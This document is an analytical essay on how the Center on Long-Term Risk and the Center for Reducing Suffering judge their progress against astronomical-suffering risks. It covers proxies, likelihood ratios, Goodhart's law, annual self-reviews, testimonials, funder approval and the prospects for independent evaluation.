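# How organisations working to prevent astronomical suffering judge their own progress

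## Why success cannot be observed, and what a substitute measure must do

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has occurred on Earth. The standard definition goes back to David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They argued that discussion of humanity's future focuses on extinction and utopia, and tends to overlook futures in which civilisation survives but contains enormous misery. One of their main worries was the settlement of space, either by humans or by artificial intelligence with goals its makers did not intend.

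A few small organisations try to make astronomical suffering less likely. They cannot observe whether they succeed, so they judge their progress by what they can observe today, such as papers, trained researchers and ideas that AI companies adopt. These measures may not indicate whether future suffering has become less likely, and checking whether they do is harder than it looks.

### S-risks and expected suffering

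People in the field sort s-risks by how the suffering would come about. *S-risks*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives three kinds. Agential s-risks come from actors who harm others on purpose, hate them or are indifferent to them, or get into conflicts that leave everyone worse off. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as suffering on factory farms is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Natural s-risks arise without any agent, and the usual example is the suffering of wild animals, repeated across many planets.

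The definition of an s-risk sets no numerical threshold. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, repeats Althaus and Gloor's wording, "cosmically significant amounts". The definition also does not subtract happiness from suffering, so a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ miserable ones still contains an s-risk, even though only about one in ten billion is miserable. Rozas (2023), in the book review *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, calls it problematic to define s-risks by the total amount of suffering. The choice of definition also changes how likely an s-risk is. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future holds at least some suffering, perhaps vastly more than Earth has seen so far, because there may be so many more individuals. If the term covers only outcomes worse than human extinction, 80,000 Hours guesses that the likelihood is very low.

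For judging progress it helps to use a quantity that needs no threshold. Expected suffering is the suffering in each possible future, weighted by the probability of that future and summed:

$$E[S] = \sum_i p_i S_i$$

In an invented example with three possible futures, one has a probability of 90% and contains 1 unit of suffering, another has 8% and 10 units, and the last has 2% and 10,000 units. Expected suffering is 0.9 + 0.8 + 200, or 201.7 units, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely future. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the worst future to the best lowers the total by about 10 units, while moving four percentage points from the middle future to the best lowers it by only 0.36. This is most of the case for working on s-risks, and it also explains why the people who do so have so little to observe, since they work on the least likely events. An organisation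 can also lower expected suffering without changing any probabilities, by making the worst future less bad.

### The two organisations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly the Foundational Research Institute, is a London charity that researches s-risks from advanced AI. When it started in July 2013, volunteers ran it without any expenses, according to its *Transparency* page, and in 2014 it spent $28,422. It developed as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and became independent at the end of 2021. Its *Team* page lists nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer fellows for 2026.

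The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says on its *About us* page that its ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, animals and any artificial minds that can suffer. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two streams of research. The first is experimental work on the "personas" of language models, meaning the character traits that a model picks up in training, and it has recently narrowed to malevolent ones. The second concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however that would have gone. CLR also runs courses and fellowships and makes grants to outside researchers.

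The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller and more philosophical. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020 (Pablo and Leo, 2020, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). CRS aims to reduce suffering as much as it can "in expectation" (Center for Reducing Suffering, *About us*), and it prioritises avoiding s-risks above all because of their scale, their likelihood and how few people work on them. It researches s-risks and suffering-focused ethics (moral views that put reducing suffering first), and gives away its books and essays. In an appeal to donors, CRS (2025) reported seven team members, equivalent to about five full-time posts according to a co-founder, and a usual budget of around $125,000 a year, rising to at least $200,000.

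Several years ago, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people in the world worked explicitly on s-risks. The two organisations also overlap, since Baumann sits on CLR's board of trustees. So there are few people who both know the subject well enough to judge the work and have no connection to the people doing it.

### Four obstacles to feedback

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count malaria cases the following year. The events that CLR and CRS worry about would come, if they come at all, after AI systems have grown far more powerful, and some only after civilisation has spread into space. Anyone who wants to influence these events has to foresee both how powerful AI will arrive and what kind of world it will make. The outcome, once known, would also not be much use as a lesson. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes the worst cases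 as lock-in, in which a large share of all sentient beings are stuck in intense misery. An organisation that learned of its failure this way could not go back and try something else.

Aviation has a similar problem because crashes are rare, and investigators partly solve it by studying near misses. Writers on s-risks have proposed a comparable approach based on risk factors, such as a lasting rise in sadism among powerful people or in the general willingness to create suffering. The idea is sensible, and in principle someone could track these factors from year to year. But the field has no consensus on which ones matter most, and a small charity would struggle to show that it had changed any of them.

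Then there is rarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an astronomical catastrophe over some period is 2.0%, and that a research programme, if it works, brings it down to 1.9%. The period passes and nothing happens. How much should that raise anyone's confidence that the programme worked? The tool for answering is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that someone gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards. A quiet period has a probability of 0.981 if the programme worked and 0.980 if it did nothing, so

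$$\frac{0.981}{0.980} \approx 1.001$$

and a person who started at even odds should move from 50% to about 50.03%.

If the catastrophe does happen, that is also only weak evidence that the programme was useless. The ratio is 0.019/0.020, or 0.95, so the same person's confidence in the programme should drop to 48.7%. The evidence is weak largely because the effect is small. If a programme cut a 50% risk to 40%, a quiet outcome would give a ratio of 1.2, enough to move even odds to about 55%, though nobody in the field claims to have an intervention with an effect that large.

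Medical researchers detect small effects on rare events by studying many cases. A conventional trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, would need about 300,000 cases in each arm to distinguish an event rate of 2.0% from one of 1.9%. Organisations working to prevent astronomical suffering cannot use this method, because each case would be an entire history of civilisation and there is only one.

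The one history that can be observed also includes the organisation, so nobody can see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Impact is the difference between the two. Suppose an AI company adopts a safeguard that CLR proposed. If the company's own engineers would have thought of it a year later, CLR's impact is one year of earlier protection, which might matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens in that year. If a university group was about to publish the same proposal, the impact is close to zero, though every visible fact (the proposal, the meeting, the adoption) is the same. A full accounting would also have to consider how CLR's researchers and donors would otherwise have used their time and money.

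Finally, the work may make things worse, which the literature on s-risks calls backfire. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) notes that measures against one risk may increase another. Both organisations accept that this applies to their own work. CRS cautions that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent. CLR runs a separate line of research on when and how to intervene robustly. In a footnote to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it explains that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, so it needs tools for telling whether its two main agendas will reduce s-risks or could worsen them.

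This last obstacle undermines the usual methods of charity evaluation more than the others do. When a bed net programme fails, it usually just wastes money, so more activity is at worst useless. Suppose instead that a programme has a 60% chance of cutting a risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, a fifth of the reduction if the programme succeeds, and doubling the programme doubles the possible harm as well as the possible good. A measure of how much an organisation does, or even of how much it changes, leaves out whether the change is for better or worse.

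### Output, uptake and impact

Organisations can only look at earlier points in the chain of causes. The papers, courses, proposals and grants an organisation produces are its output. Uptake is when other people read the papers, join the field or build the proposals into AI systems. Impact is the resulting change in expected suffering. Output is easy to see and uptake can be seen with some effort, but impact cannot be observed, for the reasons just given. Every measure of output or uptake in this field is a proxy for impact, meaning something observable that people use as evidence about an effect they cannot observe.

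In its 2022 review, CLR sets out a theory of change, a stated chain of causes from an organisation's activities to its goal. Most of its work, it says, aims to identify threats and possible interventions. For technical interventions in AI, it then plans to evaluate them and to "advocate for their inclusion in AI development". In the same review, CLR's research staff asked themselves three questions about part of this chain: whether they had made relevant progress, whether the research had reached its target audience, and what feedback peers had given. The first question concerns output, and the second concerns the beginning of uptake. None of the three was about whether expected suffering had fallen, and it is hard to see how anyone could have answered that.

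A proxy is evidence of impact only if its likelihood ratio is above one, meaning that it is more probable when the work reduces expected suffering than when it does not. It is not enough that good work would lead to the proxy, because work that changes nothing may lead to it too. Good work on s-risks produces published papers, but so does clever work that has no effect. If both kinds produce papers at the same rate, the papers are no evidence either way.

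"When it does not" covers two different cases, because work that fails to reduce expected suffering may leave it alone or may increase it. Suppose someone gives a proposal a 40% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points. Then an AI company adopts it. Ideas that nobody takes up can hardly change anything, so adoption is more probable if the proposal has some effect, in whichever direction. Call the probability of adoption 50% in the helpful case, 50% in the harmful case and 10% in the idle case. Compare this with a different observation, an experiment in which AI systems with the proposed change carry out fewer threats. Let that result have a probability of 60% if the proposal is helpful, 30% if it is idle and 20% if it is harmful. All of these numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters:

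| The proposal… | Before any evidence | After adoption by a company | After the experiment instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the risk | 40% | 53% | 62% |
| does nothing | 30% | 8% | 23% |
| raises the risk | 30% | 39% | 15% |
| Expected cut in risk (percentage points) | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

Adoption passes the test, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. But observing adoption also raises the probability of harm, from 30% to 39%, and barely changes the expected benefit, because it mostly rules out the possibility that the proposal had no effect. The experiment has a somewhat higher ratio, 2.4, but it raises the expected benefit more than fourfold because it distinguishes help from harm.

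The bottom row is easy to leave out. CRS cites a psychological study in which participants considered two competing hypotheses. They agreed that the less plausible one deserved some weight, but tended to ignore it altogether when they drew further inferences. A donor who sees a company adopt an idea and asks only whether the idea helped or was wasted makes the same mistake.

Proxies become weaker still when an organisation chooses which successes to report after seeing the results. Suppose it has ten projects, each with a 40% chance of a visible success if its general approach is sound and a 20% chance if it is unsound. A success in a project the organisation named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 50% probability that the approach is sound to 67%. If the organisation instead waits until the end of the year and reports whatever went well, the chance that it has at least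 one success to report is 99% under the sound approach and 89% under the unsound one, assuming the projects are independent. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and the probability rises only to about 53%. The same success therefore deserves much less weight when nobody committed to the project as a test beforehand.

### Why plausible links do not make a chain

Organisations that publish more do not necessarily do more good, even if they tend to have more influence and influential ideas tend to do more good. Each of these links is plausible by itself, but together they support the conclusion less than most people expect.

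Put the claim in terms of correlation, which runs from −1 (two things move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 to 1 (they move in lockstep). Suppose that across many projects output correlates at 0.7 with uptake, and uptake at 0.7 with impact. By the standards of social science these are strong relationships. With *a* for the correlation of output with uptake and *b* for that of uptake with impact, the correlation *r* of output with impact can lie anywhere in this range:

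$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both links are 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so *r* can be anything from about −0.02 to 1. Two strong positive links are therefore compatible with no relationship between what an organisation produces and the good it does.

Output can have a correlation of 0.7 with uptake, and uptake a correlation of 0.7 with impact, even when output and impact are slightly negatively correlated. This is easier to see if we treat each quantity as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If uptake is 45.6 degrees from output, and impact is another 45.6 degrees in the same direction, output and impact are about 91 degrees apart, which makes their correlation just below zero. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive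 end-to-end correlation only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.98.

For example, suppose the uptake of an idea depends equally on how much its authors publish and how much good the idea does, and that these two factors are independent. Uptake then correlates at 0.71 with both publication volume and impact, but the correlation between volume and impact is zero. A donor who paid for more papers would increase uptake without increasing impact, even though volume correlates with uptake and uptake correlates with impact.

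Output is still a real but noisy signal of impact if it affects impact only through uptake and the relationships are linear. The correlations then multiply (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and differences in output account for about 24% of the variation in impact. Work on s-risks gives particular reasons to doubt that output acts only through uptake. A paper on how AI systems might make credible threats could reach someone who wants to make threats, even if no company ever adopts the remedy in its last chapter. The paper would then do harm that no measure of uptake counts.

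Longer chains are less reliable. CLR's has at least one more link, because after a company adopts a proposal, its AI systems must also behave differently. Three links with correlations of 0.7 each give an overall correlation of 0.34 under the favourable assumption. Without that assumption, the overall correlation could be as low as −0.73. No one can check the final link, because that would require observing impact.

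### When the measure becomes the target

In practice, people change their behaviour in response to proxies. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure loses value as a measure when it becomes a target. Organisations in this field are under pressure to turn proxies into targets because they need funding. CLR wanted to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget, CRS had a gap of at least $150,000, and donors reasonably ask what their money achieved. Pressure also comes from inside, since preventive work can succeed completely and leave nothing to show for it, and most people find it easier to stay motivated by a number they can increase.

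*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the law operates, which call for different remedies.

Their regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur even when everyone behaves well. A proxy reflects both the thing it stands for and noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. Suppose a fund asks reviewers to rate proposals for reducing s-risks, and error accounts for as much of the variation in ratings as true differences in value do. If both follow a bell curve, a proposal that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. The fund is still right to choose it, but should expect only half the advantage its score suggests. The same correction applies to any list of an organisation's best projects of the year.

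The extremal variant arises when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but fails far outside it. For example, while few people know what an s-risk is, each newcomer is likely to be a careful person who found the subject through its research literature, and growth in awareness probably goes with growth in useful work. If tens of millions of people knew, they would include some who find mass suffering attractive or see it as useful for making threats. CLR's staff wrote in 2022 that they communicate carefully about s-risks and that this limits their outreach tools. An organisation that made awareness its target would have a reason to stop being careful.

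In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated because a third factor causes both, so raising the proxy directly does not advance the goal. For example, a good idea about safe Pareto improvements will tend to lead a research group both to publish more papers and to do more good. If the group's funder starts to reward papers, the group can split one result into four papers, which raises the count without changing how AI systems bargain.

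In the adversarial variant, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. Suppose an s-risk organisation announced that it would judge itself by the number of AI companies with a written policy on safe Pareto improvements. A company that wanted a reputation for responsibility could then get one easily by publishing a page of text and leaving its training methods unchanged. The organisation would record a success, and its staff might sincerely believe in it, since the company has an incentive to make the policy look convincing. Counting only the companies that let outsiders test their trained systems would make success harder to fake.

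## Annual self-assessments and outside reviews

CLR avoided numerical targets when it first set out how it would judge its own work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) contains four "deliberately vague performance questions", inspired by the reviews that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, publishes of itself:

- Long-term capacity: is CLR becoming a research group with an outsized influence on other researchers and on the people who shape the future?
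- Research progress: has its work led to progress that helps reduce s-risks, at CLR or elsewhere?
- Dissemination: has CLR communicated its research to its target audience, and has that audience engaged with it?
- Organisational health: does CLR have an effective board, staff in the right roles, appropriate evaluation of its work, reliable policies and adequate reserves?

CLR gave no reason for the vagueness, but a sensible one is that nobody can improve their score on "research progress" by splitting one paper into four. The drawback is that no answer counts as a fail, so almost any year can pass.

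The same document lists CLR's mistakes from 2019. CLR produced less written research than it intended, sought too little feedback on its guidelines for communicating about s-risks, and made two job offers that did not lead to hires. Admitting this in an appeal for donations makes the favourable parts of the document more believable. But staff could see all of these mistakes for themselves. Working on the wrong problem would be more serious, and CLR could do it for years without noticing.

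### How CLR answered its own questions

At the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put the questions to its team and wrote up one overall assessment. *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* reports successes mostly in building capacity and in internal research, with less public output. As evidence of increased capacity, it cites six new hires for the research team and a first summer fellowship.

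On research progress, CLR described the idea, developed during the year, that AI developers might coordinate on certain features of their systems so that bargaining between those systems is less likely to fail. It was also building a software library for experiments on cooperation. The question was whether this progress helps reduce s-risks, and CLR could only call the work promising. On dissemination, it listed talks at seven organisations, including OpenAI, and explained that the pandemic had stopped its workshops. It did not say whether the audiences had engaged with the ideas, which was also part of the question.

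The questions changed over the next two years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* asked "Have we made relevant research progress?" and dropped the phrase about helping to reduce s-risks from that question, though a broader question about the whole organisation still mentioned s-risks. CLR also began to ask whether it had received positive feedback from peers, and in 2022 it changed this to ask what feedback it had received. The later wording is better because it leaves room for bad news, such as CLR's report that its series of forum posts on AI conflict "didn't get much engagement".

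The most informative sentence in these reviews may be one from 2021, in which CLR said that its best candidate interventions were either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", so that it ought to do more research before trying them. In other words, CLR did not yet have a direct way of reducing s-risks that it trusted enough to use, which a donor could not have learned by counting its papers.

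### What got done and what slipped

Because CLR published its plans each year, anyone can compare them with the next review. This avoids the problem of an organisation choosing its successes afterwards. For 2021 the comparison looks like this:

| Planned for 2021 | Reported in the review of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Run the summer fellowship again | Done, with fourteen fellows |
| Try an introductory seminar on s-risks | Done twice |
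| Publish on bargaining failures between AI systems | Done, including a paper at two workshops of the machine learning conference NeurIPS |
| Work out how important malevolence is compared with other priorities | Less progress than planned, because a key researcher was ill for most of the year |
| Investigate whole fields before recommending grants | No progress; CLR usually looked at opportunities it heard of through its network |
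| Review the effects of its communication guidelines | CLR extended the guidelines after talks with the funder Open Philanthropy and put off a thorough review |
| Ask outside experts to assess its research | Not done, for lack of capacity |

CLR ran its programmes and published its papers, but it fell behind on the field investigations, the review of the guidelines and the outside assessment, which would have helped it find out whether it was doing the right things. One year is a small sample, and illness explains the shortfall on malevolence. However, the delays to the guidelines review span several years. CLR first promised to weigh the guidelines' costs and benefits at the end of 2020, then postponed this to 2021 and again to 2022. Its review of 2022 gives no result.

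At the end of 2020 CLR acknowledged that its only systematic reviews were internal. It was considering a survey of experts, in-depth assessments of particular pieces of research, and interviews. A year later CLR wrote that it did not evaluate its research systematically, that this was "not ideal", and that it had failed to carry out the plan because of a lack of capacity and its own "idiosyncratic priorities".

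The first reason is only partly convincing. CLR grew from about ten full-time posts to about fourteen that year, so it had staff but gave them other work. However, most of the growth was in research, while operations had been short of staff since 2020, and an organisation might well leave a survey of outside experts to its operations team.

The second reason is harder to overcome. A game theorist can tell CLR whether a proof is correct and new, but one who has never thought about s-risks has no particular insight into whether the theorem makes astronomical suffering less likely. Few people have thought about s-risks, and many of them have worked at CLR or received its funding. But different people could make the two judgements. Game theorists could have assessed the proofs, and researchers from other AI safety groups could have said whether they believed the argument connecting the proofs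 to safer AI. Both reviews would have fitted the 2020 plan.

By the end of 2022 CLR had settled for a more modest approach, getting feedback on its research by submitting articles to journals and conferences and by asking relevant outside researchers to comment on drafts. Peer review tests whether an argument holds up but not whether CLR has the right priorities, since referees have no reason to consider whether a paper was the best use of a charity's year. CLR also chose what to submit and whom to ask, and it shared only a minority of that year's AI conflict research with its target audiences.

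The warmest responses that CLR quoted in 2022 were to a report by its researcher Tristan Cook, who had modelled the chance that a civilisation from Earth would one day meet alien civilisations. S. Jay Olson, who has published on extraterrestrial civilisations, called the report "fascinating and complete", and Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. CLR had wanted the model mainly to inform its own priorities. The praise is good evidence that Cook's modelling was competent. It also suggests that CLR gets the clearest feedback on topics that outsiders already study, which may be far from its main agenda.

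### The review of 2025

Cook later became managing director and posted the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) review of 2025 that December. It is much shorter than the reviews from 2020 to 2022 and has no performance questions, evaluation section, list of mistakes or overall grade for the research. CLR reports its papers, follow-up research by AI companies, draft policy proposals and new hires, but it also reports that the executive director stepped down in January and the new research director left in August, and that it gave community building a lower priority as a result.

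The change has some merit. When CLR's staff called their own research progress "moderate" in 2022, the word told readers little because nobody had said what would count as poor. Follow-up work by another laboratory is at least something CLR cannot produce by itself. But the older format required staff to write a few paragraphs each year on whether the research had gone well and who had seen it, while the newer one can leave out a project that failed without attracting notice.

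The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has not yet published a review of 2026. The yearly entries on its *Transparency* page, which it updated in October 2026, end with 2025. If CLR keeps to the previous year's timetable, the next review will come out in December.

### A success that could happen without CRS

CRS has no series of self-assessments comparable to CLR's. Tobias Baumann stated its position most clearly in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum when the organisation was new. Asked what would have happened if CRS had far exceeded his expectations after ten years, he said that many more thoughtful people would share its concern about suffering and s-risks, and that research on s-risks would have spread beyond a few effective altruists, for instance into academia. He suggested that one sign of failure would be suffering-focused ideas never gaining much traction,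 though he thought there was already significant evidence against an extreme version of this. When asked whether CRS had tried to assess its impact, he said the engagement so far was encouraging, but that CRS had no procedures for measuring impact, which was "incredibly hard for what we do".

The questioner objected that the picture of success only described a world CRS would like. That world would be about as likely if CRS had no impact, because others, such as CLR, could bring it about, and the questioner asked how Baumann would tell CRS's contribution from theirs.

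The likelihood ratio shows how much force this has. Suppose that an effective CRS has a 10% chance of bringing about the growth Baumann described, whatever anyone else does, and that an ineffective CRS has no chance. Let *q* be the probability that other groups bring it about without help. If CRS is ineffective, the growth happens with probability *q*. If CRS is effective, the growth fails to happen only when both CRS and the others fail, so the ratio is

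$$\frac{1-(1-q)(1-0.1)}{q} = \frac{0.1+0.9q}{q}$$

With *q* at 5%, the ratio is 2.9, and seeing the growth would raise a 50% confidence in CRS to 74%. With *q* at 30%, the ratio is only 1.2 and confidence rises to 55%, and with *q* at 60%, it rises to just 52%. So the objection gets stronger as more other people work towards the same thing. The questioner added, in CRS's favour, that the objection applies more strongly to organisations that work on the long-term future without a focus on suffering, because there are more of them and they control more money.

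If the ideas never gain traction, which is Baumann's sign of failure, the ratio is 0.9 whatever *q* is, because the others must have failed in either case and their chance of failing cancels out. Confidence in CRS should then fall from 50% to about 47%. A donor who waited ten years for either outcome would learn rather little, unless few others were working on the problem or CRS had a much larger chance of making the difference.

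Baumann could have replied that if the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) wants suffering to decrease, it should not care who gets the credit. In CRS's *Strategic plan*, the founders say similarly that it is not vital whether CRS does the research itself, as long as a larger research project comes about. That attitude makes sense for their ultimate goal, but they still need to know what each organisation adds when deciding how to spend next year, as does a donor choosing between CRS and CLR.

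CRS and CLR both claim some credit for a 2020 essay on reducing risks from malevolent actors, written by Baumann and David Althaus, who was then at CLR. CRS cites the essay in its plan as an example of an idea that others might take up, and acknowledges in a footnote that it can claim only part of the credit. CLR's review of 2020 credits the essay with creating a new cause area for CLR and others. Neither organisation hid the other's role, but a donor who added up the achievements in both accounts would count the essay twice.

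The questioner also suggested a remedy, a small survey about the quality and impact of CRS's publications. This could help if the answers would differ between the two cases. For example, CRS could ask people who have recently begun research on s-risks what first persuaded them, without mentioning its own books. If CRS had no influence, few would name one of them. The answers would not show whether any influence was good or harmful, but they would distinguish CRS's influence from CLR's far better than the growth of the whole field does.

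### CRS's theory of change

When someone asked Baumann about CRS's theory of change in that session, he said that he and Magnus Vinding had written internal documents but published nothing. CRS has since published one in its strategic plan, which includes an interactive chart last updated in December 2025. Readers can click on each arrow to see how confident CRS is in that step, what it assumes and why.

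This is good practice. The marks of an excellent theory of change listed in *Nailing the basics*, a forum guide, include naming the evidence and assumptions behind each step and giving the relative confidence in it. Many charities only draw arrows between the steps. Here the assumption behind each arrow is stated, so a critic can dispute it.

The text of the plan, however, names no indicator that CRS watches and no result that it would count as failure. A confidence level does not supply either. Suppose, using invented figures, that CRS is 70% confident that its introductory fellowship leads people into useful research. A reader can see how sure CRS is today, but not what would change its mind. The figure would be more useful with a condition attached, for instance that CRS will lower it to 40% if fewer than five of the next thirty participants are doing such research two years later. The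 next version of the chart could then show whether CRS had learned anything.

CRS explains in its plan why it avoids using the number of people involved as an indicator. It considers thinking purely about that number misguided, because the aim is to put future people in a better position to reduce suffering, which includes a stable movement, healthy norms and better knowledge. Baumann had already said in the Sentience Institute podcast *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research* (2021) that CRS was "not so much focused on having impact now or in the next year".

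Capacity building may well be the right strategy for a field that knows so little about what to do, but it is very hard to test. Because its benefits are expected later, a lack of improvement after five or even ten years does not count against it. An organisation with this strategy needs intermediate checks even more than one that expects results soon. "Better knowledge" is perhaps the easiest part to check. CRS could record each year which of its views on priorities had changed and why.

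The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is more concrete about its plans for the coming year. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists aims for 2026 that include running the fellowship, publishing Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, attending more events and experimenting with video. Donors can check whether most of these activities happen, but CRS sets no standard for judging whether the book or the videos worked. The funding tiers also specify staffing rather than results. $100,000 would keep key staff, and $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time people.

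### Testimonials

Because there is so little formal assessment, donors have had to rely on the opinions of people who know the organisations. CLR's 2022 appeal has an appendix of four testimonials by people who, CLR says, "have a lot of context on our work". Such context helps qualify them to judge the work, but people usually gain it by working with CLR. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had been a lead researcher at CLR until that year. Michael Aird of the research group Rethink Priorities had been a CLR summer fellow in 2020. Lukas Finnveden worked at Open Philanthropy, which had awarded CLR's parent organisation $1 million in 2019.

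Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR. Finnveden said he had learned a lot from its research. Aird praised how CLR ran its fellowship and said he had drawn on it when he helped design another one. Aird's comment is the most specific of the three, since he names something he did differently because of CLR, but it is about running a fellowship and has little to do with suffering.

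Four favourable testimonials are almost no evidence that well-informed people generally think well of CLR, even if they are all sincere. Suppose CLR could have asked twenty such people and needed four who would say something favourable. If two thirds of them thought well of CLR, it would almost certainly find four. If only one third did, and their opinions were independent, it would still find four about 94% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.06.

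The remaining testimonial is mixed. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job. He said that CLR had seemed to him "to occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress", and acknowledged that this might sound like faint praise. He would endorse CLR more strongly if it spent less effort on what looked to him like "obvious dead-ends". But he said that nobody else was even trying to do the job, and he thought any progress in this area was laudable.

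CLR deserves credit for printing Soares's assessment. It is better evidence than the compliments around it, because a selection process that removes criticism would have removed it. It supports only the conclusion that a well-informed outsider, with his own strong opinions about AI, thought CLR had made some progress and wasted a good deal of effort. He did not name the dead ends, so nobody can check whether CLR later abandoned them or whether one of them turned out well. Part of his support also rests on the lack of competition, which is a reason to want the work done but is little evidence of how well CLR does it.

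A more useful exercise would be to choose whom to survey before anyone knows their opinions, and to publish every response, including refusals to answer. CLR could have done this with the survey it considered in 2020.

### Funders as judges

Large donors have more time to investigate an organisation than the public does, so a grant from one looks like informed approval. CLR names four institutional donors on its *Transparency* page: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

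Outside checks may be less thorough than they appear. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger TheZvi (2025) describes advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants as one of its recommenders. He spent well over the required hours and still found "no way to do a serious investigation of all the potentially exciting applications". He relied heavily on heuristics and urges anyone giving a substantial sum to do their own research.

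Other funds offer to do the research for their donors. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* invites people to support a pooled fund without looking into each organisation's budget, track record or likelihood of getting the money elsewhere. Founders Pledge, which also runs a fund for catastrophic risks, lists its criteria for evaluating grants. They include counterfactual impact and avoiding harm and information hazards, two of the things an organisation's own publication list leaves out. A published assessment of CLR or CRS against those two criteria would be more useful than a grant with no explanation.

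Several grants are also weaker evidence than they seem if the funders influence one another. Suppose each funder is twice as likely to support a good organisation as a poor one. Starting from even odds, four independent grants would raise the odds that the organisation is good to 16 to 1, a 94% chance. If three of the funders just follow the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, a 67% chance. CLR's case is presumably somewhere in between.

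CLR had an even closer relationship with an earlier supporter, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In 2021, CLR wrote that its good financial position was mainly due to this new nonprofit, which CLR's staff were then advising on where to give its money. If a funder takes an organisation's advice on what is important, its support for that organisation is hardly an independent opinion. The arrangement is not improper, and a funder that shares CLR's priorities is a natural client for its advice.

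Donors who distrust both testimonials and funders can compare an organisation's output with its budget. Independent reviewers have done this with AI safety organisations' research to roughly estimate average cost-effectiveness. For CLR, the result depends mostly on how one counts publications. CLR budgeted $994,000 for 2020 and lists ten pieces of public research for that year, about $99,000 each. For 2021 it budgeted $1,830,000 and published twelve, about $153,000 each, so the cost per publication rose by about half. But two of the 2020 pieces came from researchers at Google and Duke University, who were building on earlier conversations or work at CLR. Without those two, the rise is less than a quarter. Another of the 2020 pieces is a series of four posts. If we count each post separately and include the Google and Duke pieces, the cost per publication roughly doubled.

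The money also paid for fellowships, grant advice and unpublished research, and a forum post counts as much as a conference paper. A reviewer who reads the papers can correct for some of this, which makes the review more valuable, but most of its value then comes from the reviewer's judgement and very little from dividing spending by the number of publications.

### Could an independent evaluator do better?

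GiveWell evaluates other charities as well as itself, and donors to global health rely on it. No comparable evaluator covers the s-risk organisations, probably because it would have nothing to measure. CRS lists "a lack of reliable feedback loops" among the difficulties of influencing the long-term future. An evaluator would face the same difficulty, and might make its guesses look more precise than they are.

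One could reply that an evaluator does not need to see the final outcome if it can check the steps that lead to it. Evaluators of malaria-net charities mostly do this already, since nobody follows every child who sleeps under a net. For CLR, the steps might be that an AI company reads a proposal, tries it, and then trains a model that behaves differently.

The analogy works for every step but the last. Researchers have measured in trials how many lives nets save, so an evaluator who knows that people are using the nets can estimate how many lives were saved. An evaluator of CLR would have to rely on argument for that step, so two careful evaluators could agree on everything observable and still disagree about whether the result was good or bad.

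Checking the steps can still be very useful for finding failures. A proposal that no company has read has not made any company's AI safer, whatever one believes about the future. Neither has a proposal that a company adopted without any change in how its models behave. An evaluator could therefore confidently rule out some claims of impact, though it could never confirm one. That is less than GiveWell offers, but more than donors to CLR and CRS have now. The evaluator could also ask questions that staff have little incentive to ask themselves, such as what happened to last year's plan to consult outside experts.

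Cost may explain the gap as well as any principle does. CLR's 2021 budget was about $134,000 per full-time post. An evaluator with one employee at that cost would spend two thirds as much as CRS expected to spend in all of 2026. It would make little sense to pay that for an opinion on two small charities. The expense would be easier to justify if the evaluator covered many organisations that work on the long-term future, but it would then have only a few weeks a year for the s-risk groups, including the time needed to understand their unusual priorities.

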